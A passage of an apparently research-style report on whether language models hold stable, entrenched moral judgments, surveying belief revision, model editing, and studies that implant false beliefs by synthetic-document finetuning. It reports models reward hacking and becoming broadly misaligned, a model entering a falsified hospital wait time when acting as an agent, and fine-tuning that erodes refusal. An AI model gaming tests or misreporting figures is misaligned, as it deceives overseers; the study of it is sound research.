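The edits succeeded on the statement itself and barely affected other subjects, so they would have scored high on reliability and locality in an ordinary benchmark. But the transformer was right only 1% of the time when the edit should have changed a dependent answer. In one case, the researchers changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model did not make this inference. A locality test that listed her occupation among the answers to preserve would have counted this failure as a success.

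The transformer was also incoherent before anyone edited it. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation violated the laws of probability by an average of 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better, and that they gave their Bayesian agent the correct list of which properties depend on which. They also chose the agent's initial background beliefs, whereas there is no agreed starting point for moral judgments about cruelty and promises.

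### Revision within a conversation

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven language models directly against the AGM postulates, using 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios in which new information may contradict what came before. All seven usually met the postulates of success and consistency, meaning that they accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they systematically violated inclusion, which forbids adding anything that does not follow from the old beliefs together with the new sentence, and preservation, which protects beliefs that the new information does not affect. The benchmark treats these failures as departures from minimal change and from the stability of unrelated beliefs.

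Performance worsened over repeated revisions. Models kept using information that the scenario had withdrawn, and they dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Neither resisting change nor changing too readily would alone explain both mistakes. Two models with extra training in reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions but deteriorated faster over a series. Both date from early 2025, so current models may do better.

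High success has a drawback in moral matters, because a model that accepts whatever it reads would accept that burning cats is fine if it read that. *From Doyle to AGM* lists complete deference to new information among the standard criticisms of AGM.

The benchmark is only indirectly relevant to EWC or model editing because it tests revision within a conversation. The weights stay the same, and the beliefs being revised are premises in the prompt. A model can work out what follows from "all swans in this scenario are green" without believing it. Poor scores show that models handle stated premises badly, but not how firmly a model's weights encode any judgment.

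Other tests of conversation also give mixed results. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) used implicatures, which are things a speaker suggests without stating. "Some guests have left" suggests that others are still there, and adding "in fact, they all have" cancels the suggestion. On naturally occurring examples, the best model recognised such cancellations 84% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models were better at keeping a belief after an irrelevant remark than at changing one after a relevant remark. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) treats belief management as the skill of distinguishing evidence that should change a model's view from material the model should ignore. If developers can train that skill, the lack of a learned process of revision is a limit of present training rather than a permanent one.

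### Belief without stored sentences

The sceptic's objections are strongest against the idea that a belief is a sentence stored somewhere, which many philosophers reject for people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a dispositional account, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as though it were true. One example in the entry is an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves just as people do. It seems natural to say he has beliefs about tax deadlines, whatever is inside his head. Interpretationism, a related view, holds that a system has a belief if attributing it, along with other beliefs and desires, makes the system's behaviour much easier to predict.

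Both views have problems. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry, so no single disposition defines the belief. People can also hide what they believe, as a Muscovite who privately condemned Stalin's purges in 1937 would have done. Dispositionalists have responded by counting inner reactions, such as feeling surprise, among the relevant dispositions, which makes the account harder to apply to a language model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that versions limited to outward behaviour imply that language agents, programs built around language models, have beliefs. On Eric Schwitzgebel's broader version, a being with only some of the usual dispositions is a borderline believer.

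Another objection is that believing requires the ability to change one's mind in response to strong evidence, which a model with fixed weights may lack. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) replies by distinguishing dispositional beliefs, which would be in the weights, from occurrent beliefs, which would be in the activations that a prompt produces. A model could change its occurrent beliefs during a conversation even if it can't change its dispositional ones. This reply defends the claim that a model has some beliefs, but it weakens the case for entrenchment, because the beliefs that can respond to evidence may last no longer than the conversation.

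Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the interpretationist idea in an experiment. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 responses, including a stated probability, graded judgments, and decisions about bets and costly errors. They asked whether a single number z between 0 and 1, representing the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 responses. In their statistical model, each decision has a threshold, and the higher z is, the more likely the language model is to act.

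The researchers estimated z from some responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions changed more when the same choice was presented as a bet instead of a cost. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the full estimate.

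This is good evidence that capable models have something that works like a degree of belief about factual matters. It also suggests that the belief belongs partly to the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case and then asked for a probability. About half the variation in the answers came from which passage the model had written. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, takes a similar position on philosophical grounds. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to entities tied to particular conversations, not to the model in the abstract.

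### Which models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues reply that the sceptic is right about some models and wrong about others. They start from the idea that a false belief is defective, whereas imagining something false is not a defect. A model that has only learned to predict text works properly when its internal states help it match the text, whether or not the text is true. Such a model has no beliefs in their sense and is arational, like a toaster. If developers then train it to be truthful, truth can become a standard for its internal states, which makes them beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so norms of coherence apply to that model even if it often breaks them.

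They extend the argument to credences, which they define from a model's probabilities of answering yes or no to the question whether p is the case:

cr(p) = (probability of assent) / (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

If a model assents with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2 and otherwise evades the question, its credence is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75. A theorem by James Joyce shows why credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 that burning a cat is wrong and 0.6 that it is not wrong. The usual penalty for inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The model's penalty is 0.45 if the act is wrong and 0.65 if it is not. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, would have lower penalties in both cases, about 0.41 and 0.61.

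The argument works only if moral judgments are true or false, which some philosophers deny. It also requires developers to reward moral answers for being correct and not just for pleasing raters. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for truthfulness in general.

Even a coherent set of credences would not give an entrenchment ordering. In the Bayesian counting model above, a belief with a higher credence need not be harder to give up, although Hofweber and colleagues say it is. For example, two agents may be choosing between two possibilities. One has seen eight observations for the first possibility and none against, so its credence in that possibility is 9/10. The other has seen 89 for and nine against, so its credence is also 0.9 (90/100). After ten more observations against, the first agent's credence falls to 9/20, or 0.45, and the second's only to 90/110, or about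 0.82.

People don't have closed and consistent belief sets either, which is why Levi interpreted a belief set as a set of commitments. Smolin and Wilder note that people show the same kinds of inconsistency as language models, such as choosing differently when the same problem is described differently. So incoherence alone doesn't show that a model has no beliefs. But the comparison with people supports this only if the norms of closure and consistency apply to the model, since a toaster that doesn't meet those norms isn't making a mistake.

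### Entrenchment as a ranking of dispositions

If the dispositional account is the only one that survives, a network's judgment that cruelty is wrong is a pattern of responses in which it agrees with the rule in various wordings, applies it to hedgehogs, objects to cruelty in a story and declines to help with cruelty. This report defines a moral judgment in much the same way. Part of the concept of entrenchment still applies, because an observer can derive an ordering from what an agent gives up, without finding stored sentences. The cruelty rule would be more entrenched than the promise rule if its pattern persisted when the two conflicted.

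Such a ranking would be less definite than Gärdenfors's. A belief set either contains a sentence or does not, but a network can lose part of a pattern, such as its refusals, and keep the rest. If a network's verdicts about cruelty are robust and its refusals fragile, while the reverse is true for promises, then the judgment about cruelty ranks higher when we test verdicts and lower when we test refusals. Dominance can also fail, as it can for the cost of rejection.

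The ranking would also depend on the kind of pressure, since a judgment that withstands every argument from a user may disappear after a small amount of training. A judgment that a user can argue away in a few minutes may also return intact in the next conversation.

In the AGM model, the ordering determines which beliefs survive, but on the dispositional account it only summarises which dispositions have survived, so it can't explain why they did. It could still help with prediction if a ranking derived from one set of conflicts held in the next. For factual questions, Smolin and Wilder's degrees of belief do predict responses in new domains, but the experiments included no moral questions and did not measure resistance to change.

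## Whether moral judgments are protected or only answers on tested inputs

EWC, AlphaEdit and GuardSpace all compute their protection from a sample of inputs: reference data, a list of facts, or a few hundred harmful prompts. If a network protected this way is fine-tuned and still answers that burning a cat for fun is wrong, it may have kept the judgment or only the answer. To count as entrenchment in weights, edits or activations, the judgment itself must survive. A sceptic who thinks the network has no beliefs expects only answers to survive.

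### What a judgment adds to a set of answers

A printed list of a thousand questions about cruelty to cats, each followed by the word "wrong", contains a thousand right answers, but the list doesn't judge anything. A person who judges that cruelty to animals for fun is wrong also recognises such cruelty when it is worded differently or involves a case she has never considered, such as hedgehogs. She reasons from the judgment, so if a town asks her which stalls to allow at its fair, she rejects one where visitors pay to throw stones at ducks. She acts on the judgment by refusing to run that stall herself, and she keeps the judgment when someone challenges it with a bad argument.

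A network can do some of these things without the others. For example, it can register a request as harmful and still carry it out. Challenges are the hardest to score, because a good argument should sometimes change the model's judgment. A fair test therefore uses challenges that give no good reason to change it, such as a user only repeating that the model is mistaken.

### Why a sample guarantees nothing beyond itself

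For any finite sample of inputs, there are functions that match the network on the whole sample and differ from it everywhere else. Fixing the sampled answers can't rule these functions out, so protecting other answers requires an assumption about how the network generalises. EWC assumes that unsampled verdicts depend on the same parameters as verdicts on the reference data. Replay assumes that training which preserves the stored answers also preserves similar ones.

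For projections, we can write the assumption down and check it. Suppose a method allows only updates of the form ΔP to a layer with weights W, where P removes every direction that the sampled activations use. Split the activation h of a new prompt into a part s, which is a combination of sampled activations, and a remainder r perpendicular to all of them. Then

(W + ΔP)h − Wh = ΔPs + ΔPr = Δr

The update has no effect on s, so all the change comes from r. The size of the change is at most ‖Δ‖ × ‖r‖, where ‖Δ‖ is the largest factor by which Δ can stretch a vector. A developer could compute r for prompts about hedgehogs before training starts. A small r would be a reason to expect the protection to cover hedgehogs, at least in that layer and for updates of moderate size. A large r would mean that the projection does nothing to stop the verdict from changing, though the verdict might still stay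 the same.

Testing after training gives a different kind of assurance, which also depends on an assumption. Suppose a developer runs 300 independent test prompts and the network gives the right verdict on all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% that is about 0.049, so the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n tests without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests.

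The bound holds only for inputs from the same source as the tests. If a tenth of real inputs are of a kind the tests never included, such as tasks in which the model acts for a user, the network could fail on all of them, and its overall failure rate could be nearly 11%. The tests must also be independent. If the 300 prompts are ten scenarios in thirty wordings each, and all wordings of a scenario pass or fail together, there are really only ten tests, and the bound rises to about 26%. If the developer chose the strength of the protection because it passed these 300 prompts, those prompts are no longer a fair test of it.

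### The belief-depth study

The most thorough attempt to tell a belief from a set of answers concerns facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false claims in language models and measured their belief depth by three criteria:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it.
- Robustness: the model keeps the claim when it examines its own beliefs or someone argues against it.
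- Internal representation: the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Nine were egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Five concerned events from before the model's training data ended, including a 2022 vote in which Kansas supposedly approved an amendment removing abortion rights. The last five concerned events after that date, so the model had no information contradicting them.

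The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) and used the best one. For mechanistic editing, they broke each story into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit. The third method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), trains the model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the claim were true. They used 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

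The generality tests used tasks that the implanted claim should affect. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use 450°F in code for a smart oven and allow for the extra wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The paper gives most of the belief rates only in charts, but the ordering of the methods is clear. Models with prompting or SDF used most of the claims in related tasks, and the main exception was egregious claims. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a story without the rest, and inserting more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

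Only beliefs implanted with SDF held up under challenge. In one test, the instructions told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The SDF model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed, while the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model correctly answered that voters had defeated it. SDF beliefs also mostly survived a four-turn debate with another model. On a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, longer thinking made little difference, and the model switched sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Egregious claims held up less well. A model with the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

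A shallow edit can change a model's answer and leave the belief behind it in place. AlphaEdit targeted the Kansas vote directly, yet the old belief came back when the model was told to rely on common sense. The constraint that protects listed facts can't explain this, because the vote was the fact being edited.

### What truth probes detected

Slocum and colleagues first trained ordinary truth probes on true and false statements. After prompting or SDF, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. But the prompted models had abandoned the implanted claims under pressure, so passing an ordinary probe does not show that a belief is robust.

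They then ran a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained adversarial probes to find any single direction that separated the false claims from the rest. Each probe trained on 59 of the 60 topics and was tested on the remaining one. The probes still detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed eight SDF claims from the most plausible groups: all five about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

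The probes may have picked up a quirk of the synthetic documents, which used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, so detecting an implanted claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it. Including implanted true claims controls for some such differences but perhaps not all. The result does show that a claim can pass many behavioural tests and still differ internally from ordinary knowledge.

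Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of different prompts used to write them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. Using more prompts made little difference to how the model answered direct questions, but it greatly improved how well the training generalized. This matters for protecting judgments because training on many wordings of one statement can teach a model the right answers without teaching it what follows from them, and direct questions won't reveal the difference.

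### Later work on implanted beliefs

Later work shows that tests of belief can mislead. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models trained with SDF reliably expressed the implanted beliefs about which behaviours earn rewards when asked directly, but often didn't show those beliefs in other tasks. The researchers changed the training recipe to make the beliefs more available.

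Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to treat any claim inside a special tag in the prompt as its own knowledge. They counted the model as believing a claim if it acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims absent from training, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. But these test claims came from the same synthetic generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower on false claims from two public datasets. The beliefs were also weaker than SDF beliefs when a user pushed back.

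Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. The measured belief rate rose again, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. Developers would face the same problem if they protected a moral judgment by training the model on the same prompts they later used to test it.

A model might also be playing the part of someone who holds the belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that implanting a belief does not rule this out, because researchers check an implanted belief with essentially the same methods as any other. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against simple pretence. They put models in situations where acting on the false claim would cause real harm. A model told to pretend largely dropped the subtle claims and those about past events, while the SDF model kept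 them more often.

### Applying the criteria to moral judgments

Slocum and colleagues studied only isolated facts and list normative beliefs among the things they did not test. Their criteria need several changes to apply to a judgment such as "cruelty to animals for fun is wrong".

With facts, the researchers knew the truth and could sort each response by whether it fit the true or the false account. Moral questions often have no agreed answer to sort by, so a developer who wants to know whether a judgment survived training can instead compare the model's verdicts before and after. This comparison measures whether the judgment persisted, but not whether it was right.

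A moral verdict may also rightly depend on context. Burning a cat for fun and cremating a dead pet both involve burning a cat, but a network should condemn only the first. The test therefore needs pairs of cases that differ in a morally relevant way, where the verdict should change, as well as pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways, where it should stay the same. Without the first kind, a network that condemned everything would look perfectly stable.

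Estimating a bakery's budget has no exact moral counterpart, but other practical tasks can serve the same purpose. A developer could ask for the rules of a village fair without mentioning animals and check whether the rules allow the duck stall. Probes need more care, because a probe trained on factual statements may not transfer to moral ones, and a probe trained on "wrong" and "acceptable" acts might detect unpleasant words or social disapproval.

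The closest existing test of an evaluative belief, Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), gives reason for caution. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can become broadly misaligned, for example by trying to undermine human oversight. Telling the model during training that the hacking is acceptable can prevent this broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny asked whether a prior belief would work as well as the instruction. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix flaws.

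The belief passed their behavioural tests, adapted from the belief-depth study. The model described reward hacking more favourably, applied this attitude to related tasks, and kept it under adversarial prompting and debate. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, where cheating was the way to score. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for models that had not read the documents. The belief made misalignment worse, while the simple instruction still prevented it.

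SDF did steer later learning when the association was new. Models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances adopted those stances when they later learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create associations but has trouble overriding existing ones, such as the link between hacking and misconduct. If they are right, that link resisted change in a way that the behavioural tests of belief did not detect.

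### How stable moral verdicts are

We need to know whether the network had a moral judgment before we can ask whether training preserves it. If the network's verdict already changed with the wording, protection can't keep it constant across wordings.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote each one in 11 ways and collected verdicts from four models of late 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Surface edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than noise, since the models disagreed with themselves 4% to 13% of the time when asked the same thing again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Some 37.9% of the disputes kept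 their verdict under surface edits but lost it when the point of view changed, so testing with small rewordings would have missed the instability.

The form of the question mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions or asked for the explanation before the verdict, the structured versions agreed 67.6% of the time. Only 35.7% of combinations of model and case had the same verdict under all three ways of asking, one of which gave no instructions. Some of this disagreement may come from sorting free-form replies into five categories, a task on which two human annotators agreed 66.1% of the time.

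Van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that moral judgment has no defined correct answer, so these figures are not simple error rates. A first-person story may also tell the reader something about its narrator. Judgments changed most easily in cases where nobody was clearly to blame, and a judgment about clear cruelty might be much more stable. But a change in judgment that depends on whether the explanation comes first is hard to justify morally.

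A model that becomes more stable under one kind of change may also not become more stable under another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained by reinforcement learning to argue about moral questions. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% after. But when both parties to a story told it in turn, the model sided with whoever was telling it almost as often after training (44.0%) as before (45.3%). Without any training, four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced the effect of ordering to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%. Four arbitrary examples also reduced the effect of ordering, to 4.3%, but the model still sided with the narrator 48.8% of the time.

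Argument has been tested less than rewording, and the results are mixed. In the forum disputes, adding a sentence that said most people blamed the narrator tended to increase the blame, while self-justification often backfired. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) included 40 scenarios in which a user pushed back without new evidence, and the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct resisted in 34 of them. The effect of pressure to agree therefore varies across models and settings.

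### Whether actions match verdicts

The rest of Reblitz-Richardson's experiment compared what models judge right with what they do. In one version of each scenario, the model judged which option a person should choose, and in the other it acted as that person and chose. For example, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for Dana's job requires a figure below 30. OLMo-3 consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. Acting as Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

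Across the scenarios where pressure had some effect, the model took an action it had judged wrong in 19% of cases. The figure was 10% when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure, for instance by deleting the bonus, and 58% when the instructions ordered the wrong action. The 19% is not a rate for scenarios in general, because these were selected using the model's own actions. Part of the gap between judgment and action arises because the model reasoned before judging but acted immediately, which is why the comparison without pressure matters. The extra gap due to pressure is borderline when measured by majority choice, with an interval that reaches zero, but clearer in the model's probabilities, at 0.054 with an interval from 0.021 to 0.086.

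Even judgments that hold across wordings can fail to govern action. OLMo-3's preferred option changed under paraphrase in 30% of scenarios, and an unstable judgment could produce such a gap by chance. But in the scenarios where OLMo-3 gave the same judgment on all four versions of the question, the extra gap in probabilities was larger, at 0.079.

The gap depends on how developers train a model after pretraining. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had it, but Tulu 3, which another developer built from the same pretrained weights, showed no detectable gap. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B also showed none. When the models with a gap could reason before acting, their choices moved closer to their judgments. However, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards following a written rule when doing so harmed an absent third party. OLMo-3 may therefore have been acting more on a judgment about obeying rules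 than on one about harm.

Questionnaires are a poor guide to choices too. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with the values behind their choices in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people, so a weak match does not by itself show that models lack values. The models' choices varied less across prompts than their questionnaire answers did, which makes choices the better starting point for measuring a disposition. All these tests are small, closed exercises, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the gap between judgment and behaviour widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents with conflicting goals.

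### How each candidate fares

The table applies these distinctions to the five candidates for the role of entrenchment.

| Candidate | What it protects | On which inputs | Evidence beyond those inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output behaviour | Nothing: the formula changes whenever the answers do | None | None |
| EWC | Parameters that past answers depend on | Reference data | Maths skills survived training on Lithuanian text; refusal survived unevenly |
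| Locality | Chosen answers, or a layer's outputs for chosen facts | Test prompts or sampled facts | Single edits shifted moral accuracy elsewhere; refusal declined after thousands of edits |
| Protected representations | Activations, or a layer's outputs | Sampled harmful prompts | Refusal extended to explicit harmful requests from other collections |
| No belief set | Nothing | None | Verdicts vary with framing and can differ from actions, but capable models' factual answers often fit one degree of belief |

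Protected representations and replay have the best evidence of carrying over to new wordings, but that evidence is about refusal. The most direct evidence about moral verdicts is on locality, where CounterMoral and BehaviorBench support different conclusions.

None of these experiments protected a moral judgment and then tested what it entails, how the model reasons from it and whether the model acts on it. The sceptic's case is also incomplete, because instability in difficult disputes does not show that a network lacks a stable judgment about torturing animals, and Reblitz-Richardson's results show that not all models have a gap between verdict and action.

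### An experiment with withheld cases

An experiment could settle the matter for a particular model and judgment by protecting the judgment with one set of inputs and testing it with another. It would begin with judgments that the model already holds firmly across wordings, entailed cases and actions. The researchers would divide the inputs by type. The protection set might contain statements of the cruelty rule and verdicts about cats, in many wordings. The withheld set would contain verdicts about hedgehogs and ducks, advice about the village fair, and situations in which the model can profit from cruelty. The researchers would not use the withheld set to compute the protection or choose its strength.

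The researchers would then make copies of the model, protect the judgment in each with a different method, and train all of them against it indirectly. Each copy might, for instance, run a simulated fair in which stalls that torment animals earn the most, with no text stating that cruelty is acceptable. The training would be indirect because training on the opposite verdicts would mostly test whether the protection could outweigh new examples on the same prompts. The researchers would also train an unprotected copy to measure how much damage the training does, and another copy on a fair without animals to measure how much of that damage comes from training in general. All the protected copies should learn to run the fair about equally well, because otherwise a method that prevents learning would appear to protect the judgment best.

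The following invented figures show what the results could look like, as the share of cases in which the model keeps its original judgment.

| Copy of the model | Protected prompts | Withheld cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 92% |
| After training, no protection | 40% | 36% |
| After training, method A | 96% | 39% |
| After training, method B | 95% | 80% |

Method B protected something much closer to a judgment than method A, which protected only answers. The two methods perform almost equally on the protected prompts, where A saves 56 percentage points and B saves 55. On the withheld cases, A saves only 3 points, about 5% of its original benefit, and with 300 independent cases a difference that small could easily be chance. B saves 44 points on the same cases, or 80% of its original benefit.

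The researchers should report entailed verdicts, reasoning, actions and responses to challenge separately, since an average could hide a model that condemns the duck stall but still opens one. They should also include cases where the verdict ought to differ, such as a vet painlessly putting down a dying cat, to detect whether the model has only learned to condemn everything involving animals. They could also repeat the experiment with two protection sets of equal size, one made of paraphrases of the cruelty rule and the other of varied stories, decisions and arguments. If variety helps protect judgments as it helped Slocum and colleagues implant beliefs, both sets should preserve the direct verdict, but the varied set should preserve the judgment in more of the withheld cases.

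## Whether resistance to change amounts to an ordering of judgments

Even if a method protected the whole judgment against cruelty, including cruelty to hedgehogs, that resistance to change would not by itself determine which of two judgments the network would lose when it can't keep both.

### Two equally protected judgments in conflict

Suppose a developer protects the cruelty rule and the promise rule with EWC. Each rule has a margin of 2 and depends on its own parameter, which has stiffness 4, so reversing either one incurs a penalty of ½ × 4 × 2² = 8. The developer then trains the network on stories about people who have promised to do something cruel. The labels imply that the two rules can't both be right, but they don't determine which one is wrong.

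The penalty can't settle the conflict because it is 8 either way. If the developer multiplies λ by ten, both penalties rise to 80, which makes the network much harder to change but leaves the tie in place. Something else has to break the tie, such as the random order of the examples. If the stories describe the animals at length and mention the promise in passing, training may push harder against the cruelty rule, and the network then gives up that rule first. The network might also keep both rules and memorise the stories as exceptions.

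When new information rules out holding two judgments together, an agent with an entrenchment ordering gives up the less entrenched one, however the information is worded. If the two are equally entrenched, contraction removes both. In a network, which judgment changes depends both on how hard the data push against each and on how strongly each resists. Evidence of an ordering therefore requires data that push equally against both.

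### Elasticity and the volume of training data

One theory does predict which of two learned behaviours gives way. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it briefly. If new data disturb a model trained on several datasets, then for each dataset D_i

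F ∝ |D_i| × ΔD_KL(p_θ ‖ D_i)

Here |D_i| is the size of the dataset, and ΔD_KL is the change in the divergence between the model's outputs and that dataset. F is the same for every dataset, just as springs joined end to end all carry the same force and the softest stretches most. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. The proof assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation. It also assumes that the model is fitted to all the datasets at once, but developers train on them in sequence.

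In the first experiment, the researchers saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones (forwards) and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. For Llama2-7B on general instructions, the loss between the first two checkpoints was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the target outputs are, so a lower loss doesn't by itself prove that the model tends to return to its earlier state.

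In the second experiment, which produced the rebound finding, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster at first, and then the decline slowed. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

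This fits poorly with the simplest reading of the formula, under which ten times as many safe answers should make safe behaviour ten times as stiff. Ji and colleagues explain the rapid fall by arguing that the more heavily aligned model has moved further from its pretrained behaviour, so the pull back is stronger.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation. In the simplest case of their theory, the force that returns a model to its earlier behaviour is

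rebound = −pN₊ + (1 − p)N₋

where p is the probability of an aligned answer. N₊ measures how narrow the aligned answers are. It is 1 if the model always chooses the same next word and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. N₋ is the same measure for the other answers. If p = 0.9 and both measures are 0.5, the force is −0.40, towards misalignment. If p = 0.1, it is +0.40, towards alignment. If the aligned answers are more varied, with N₊ = 0.1, the force at p = 0.9 shrinks to −0.04.

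The experiments fit this pattern, though they could not measure the forces directly. Models trained to be safe returned quickly to their starting point when trained on unsafe answers, however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained to be misaligned returned just as readily when trained on harmless answers. Safety learned from answers that followed a fixed template also faded faster than safety learned from varied answers, even when the later training data had nothing to do with safety.

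### Which training examples trigger reversion

Bach and colleagues, whose selection method outperformed EWC at preserving refusal, also asked which examples pull a model back. They chose 3,000 of 15,000 harmless instructions, taking those with the largest gradients, those with gradients close to the median, or a random sample. They measured safety by the attack success rate and by how well refusal held up under random perturbations of the weights.

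| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B: robustness retained | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | LLaMA-3.1-8B: robustness retained | LLaMA-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.1% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 62.2% | 18.4% | 72.2% | 15.1% |
| Random | 72.6% | 12.7% | 78.0% | 9.8% |
| Median gradients | 83.4% | 5.8% | 87.6% | 4.9% |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients also left the models' outputs closer to those of the pretrained model and further from those of the aligned one. Limiting the size of each gradient helped little, so the choice of examples matters more than the size of the steps. The evidence about direction is weaker. Large gradients pointed somewhat more towards the pretrained weights in parts of the final layer, but not in the middle layers.

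### Unintended entrenchment or inertia

Elasticity is arguably an unintended kind of entrenchment, since it comes in degrees and results from past learning. Unlike a uniform penalty, it also predicts that behaviour with more data behind it will outlast behaviour with less. If millions of pretraining texts treat a cruel prank as funny and a few thousand later examples condemn it, the model should lose the condemnation first. Huang and colleagues add evidence that training leaves a lasting trace that behaviour alone would not reveal. After they reversed a model's training until its safety score was back near the baseline, the model relearned safety faster if the original training had been longer.

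The case for inertia is stronger, because elasticity ranks whole distributions of text and applies to the habit of writing long answers as much as to any moral judgment. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, whose terse targets differed from the aligned model's wordy style. The model therefore lost safety because of the format of the answers, without any moral conflict. The elastic pull also restores alignment as readily as it removes it.

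Ranking judgments by data volume would also conflict with dominance. Texts that state a general rule against cruelty probably far outnumber texts about hedgehogs, so the rule would rank above the hedgehog verdict that it entails. Elasticity therefore looks like inertia that is sometimes greater for one judgment than for another. Only tests on the judgments themselves can show whether it ever yields a consistent ranking.

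### Orderings in a model's answers

Most attempts to recover a ranking ask a model to choose, without changing its weights. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 20 models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served different values, such as truthfulness or care. The researchers scored 16 values with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by wins and losses. The leading models all put privacy first or second. When asked directly which value mattered more, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th, and the correlations between the rankings they stated and the rankings their choices revealed were −0.115 and −0.318.

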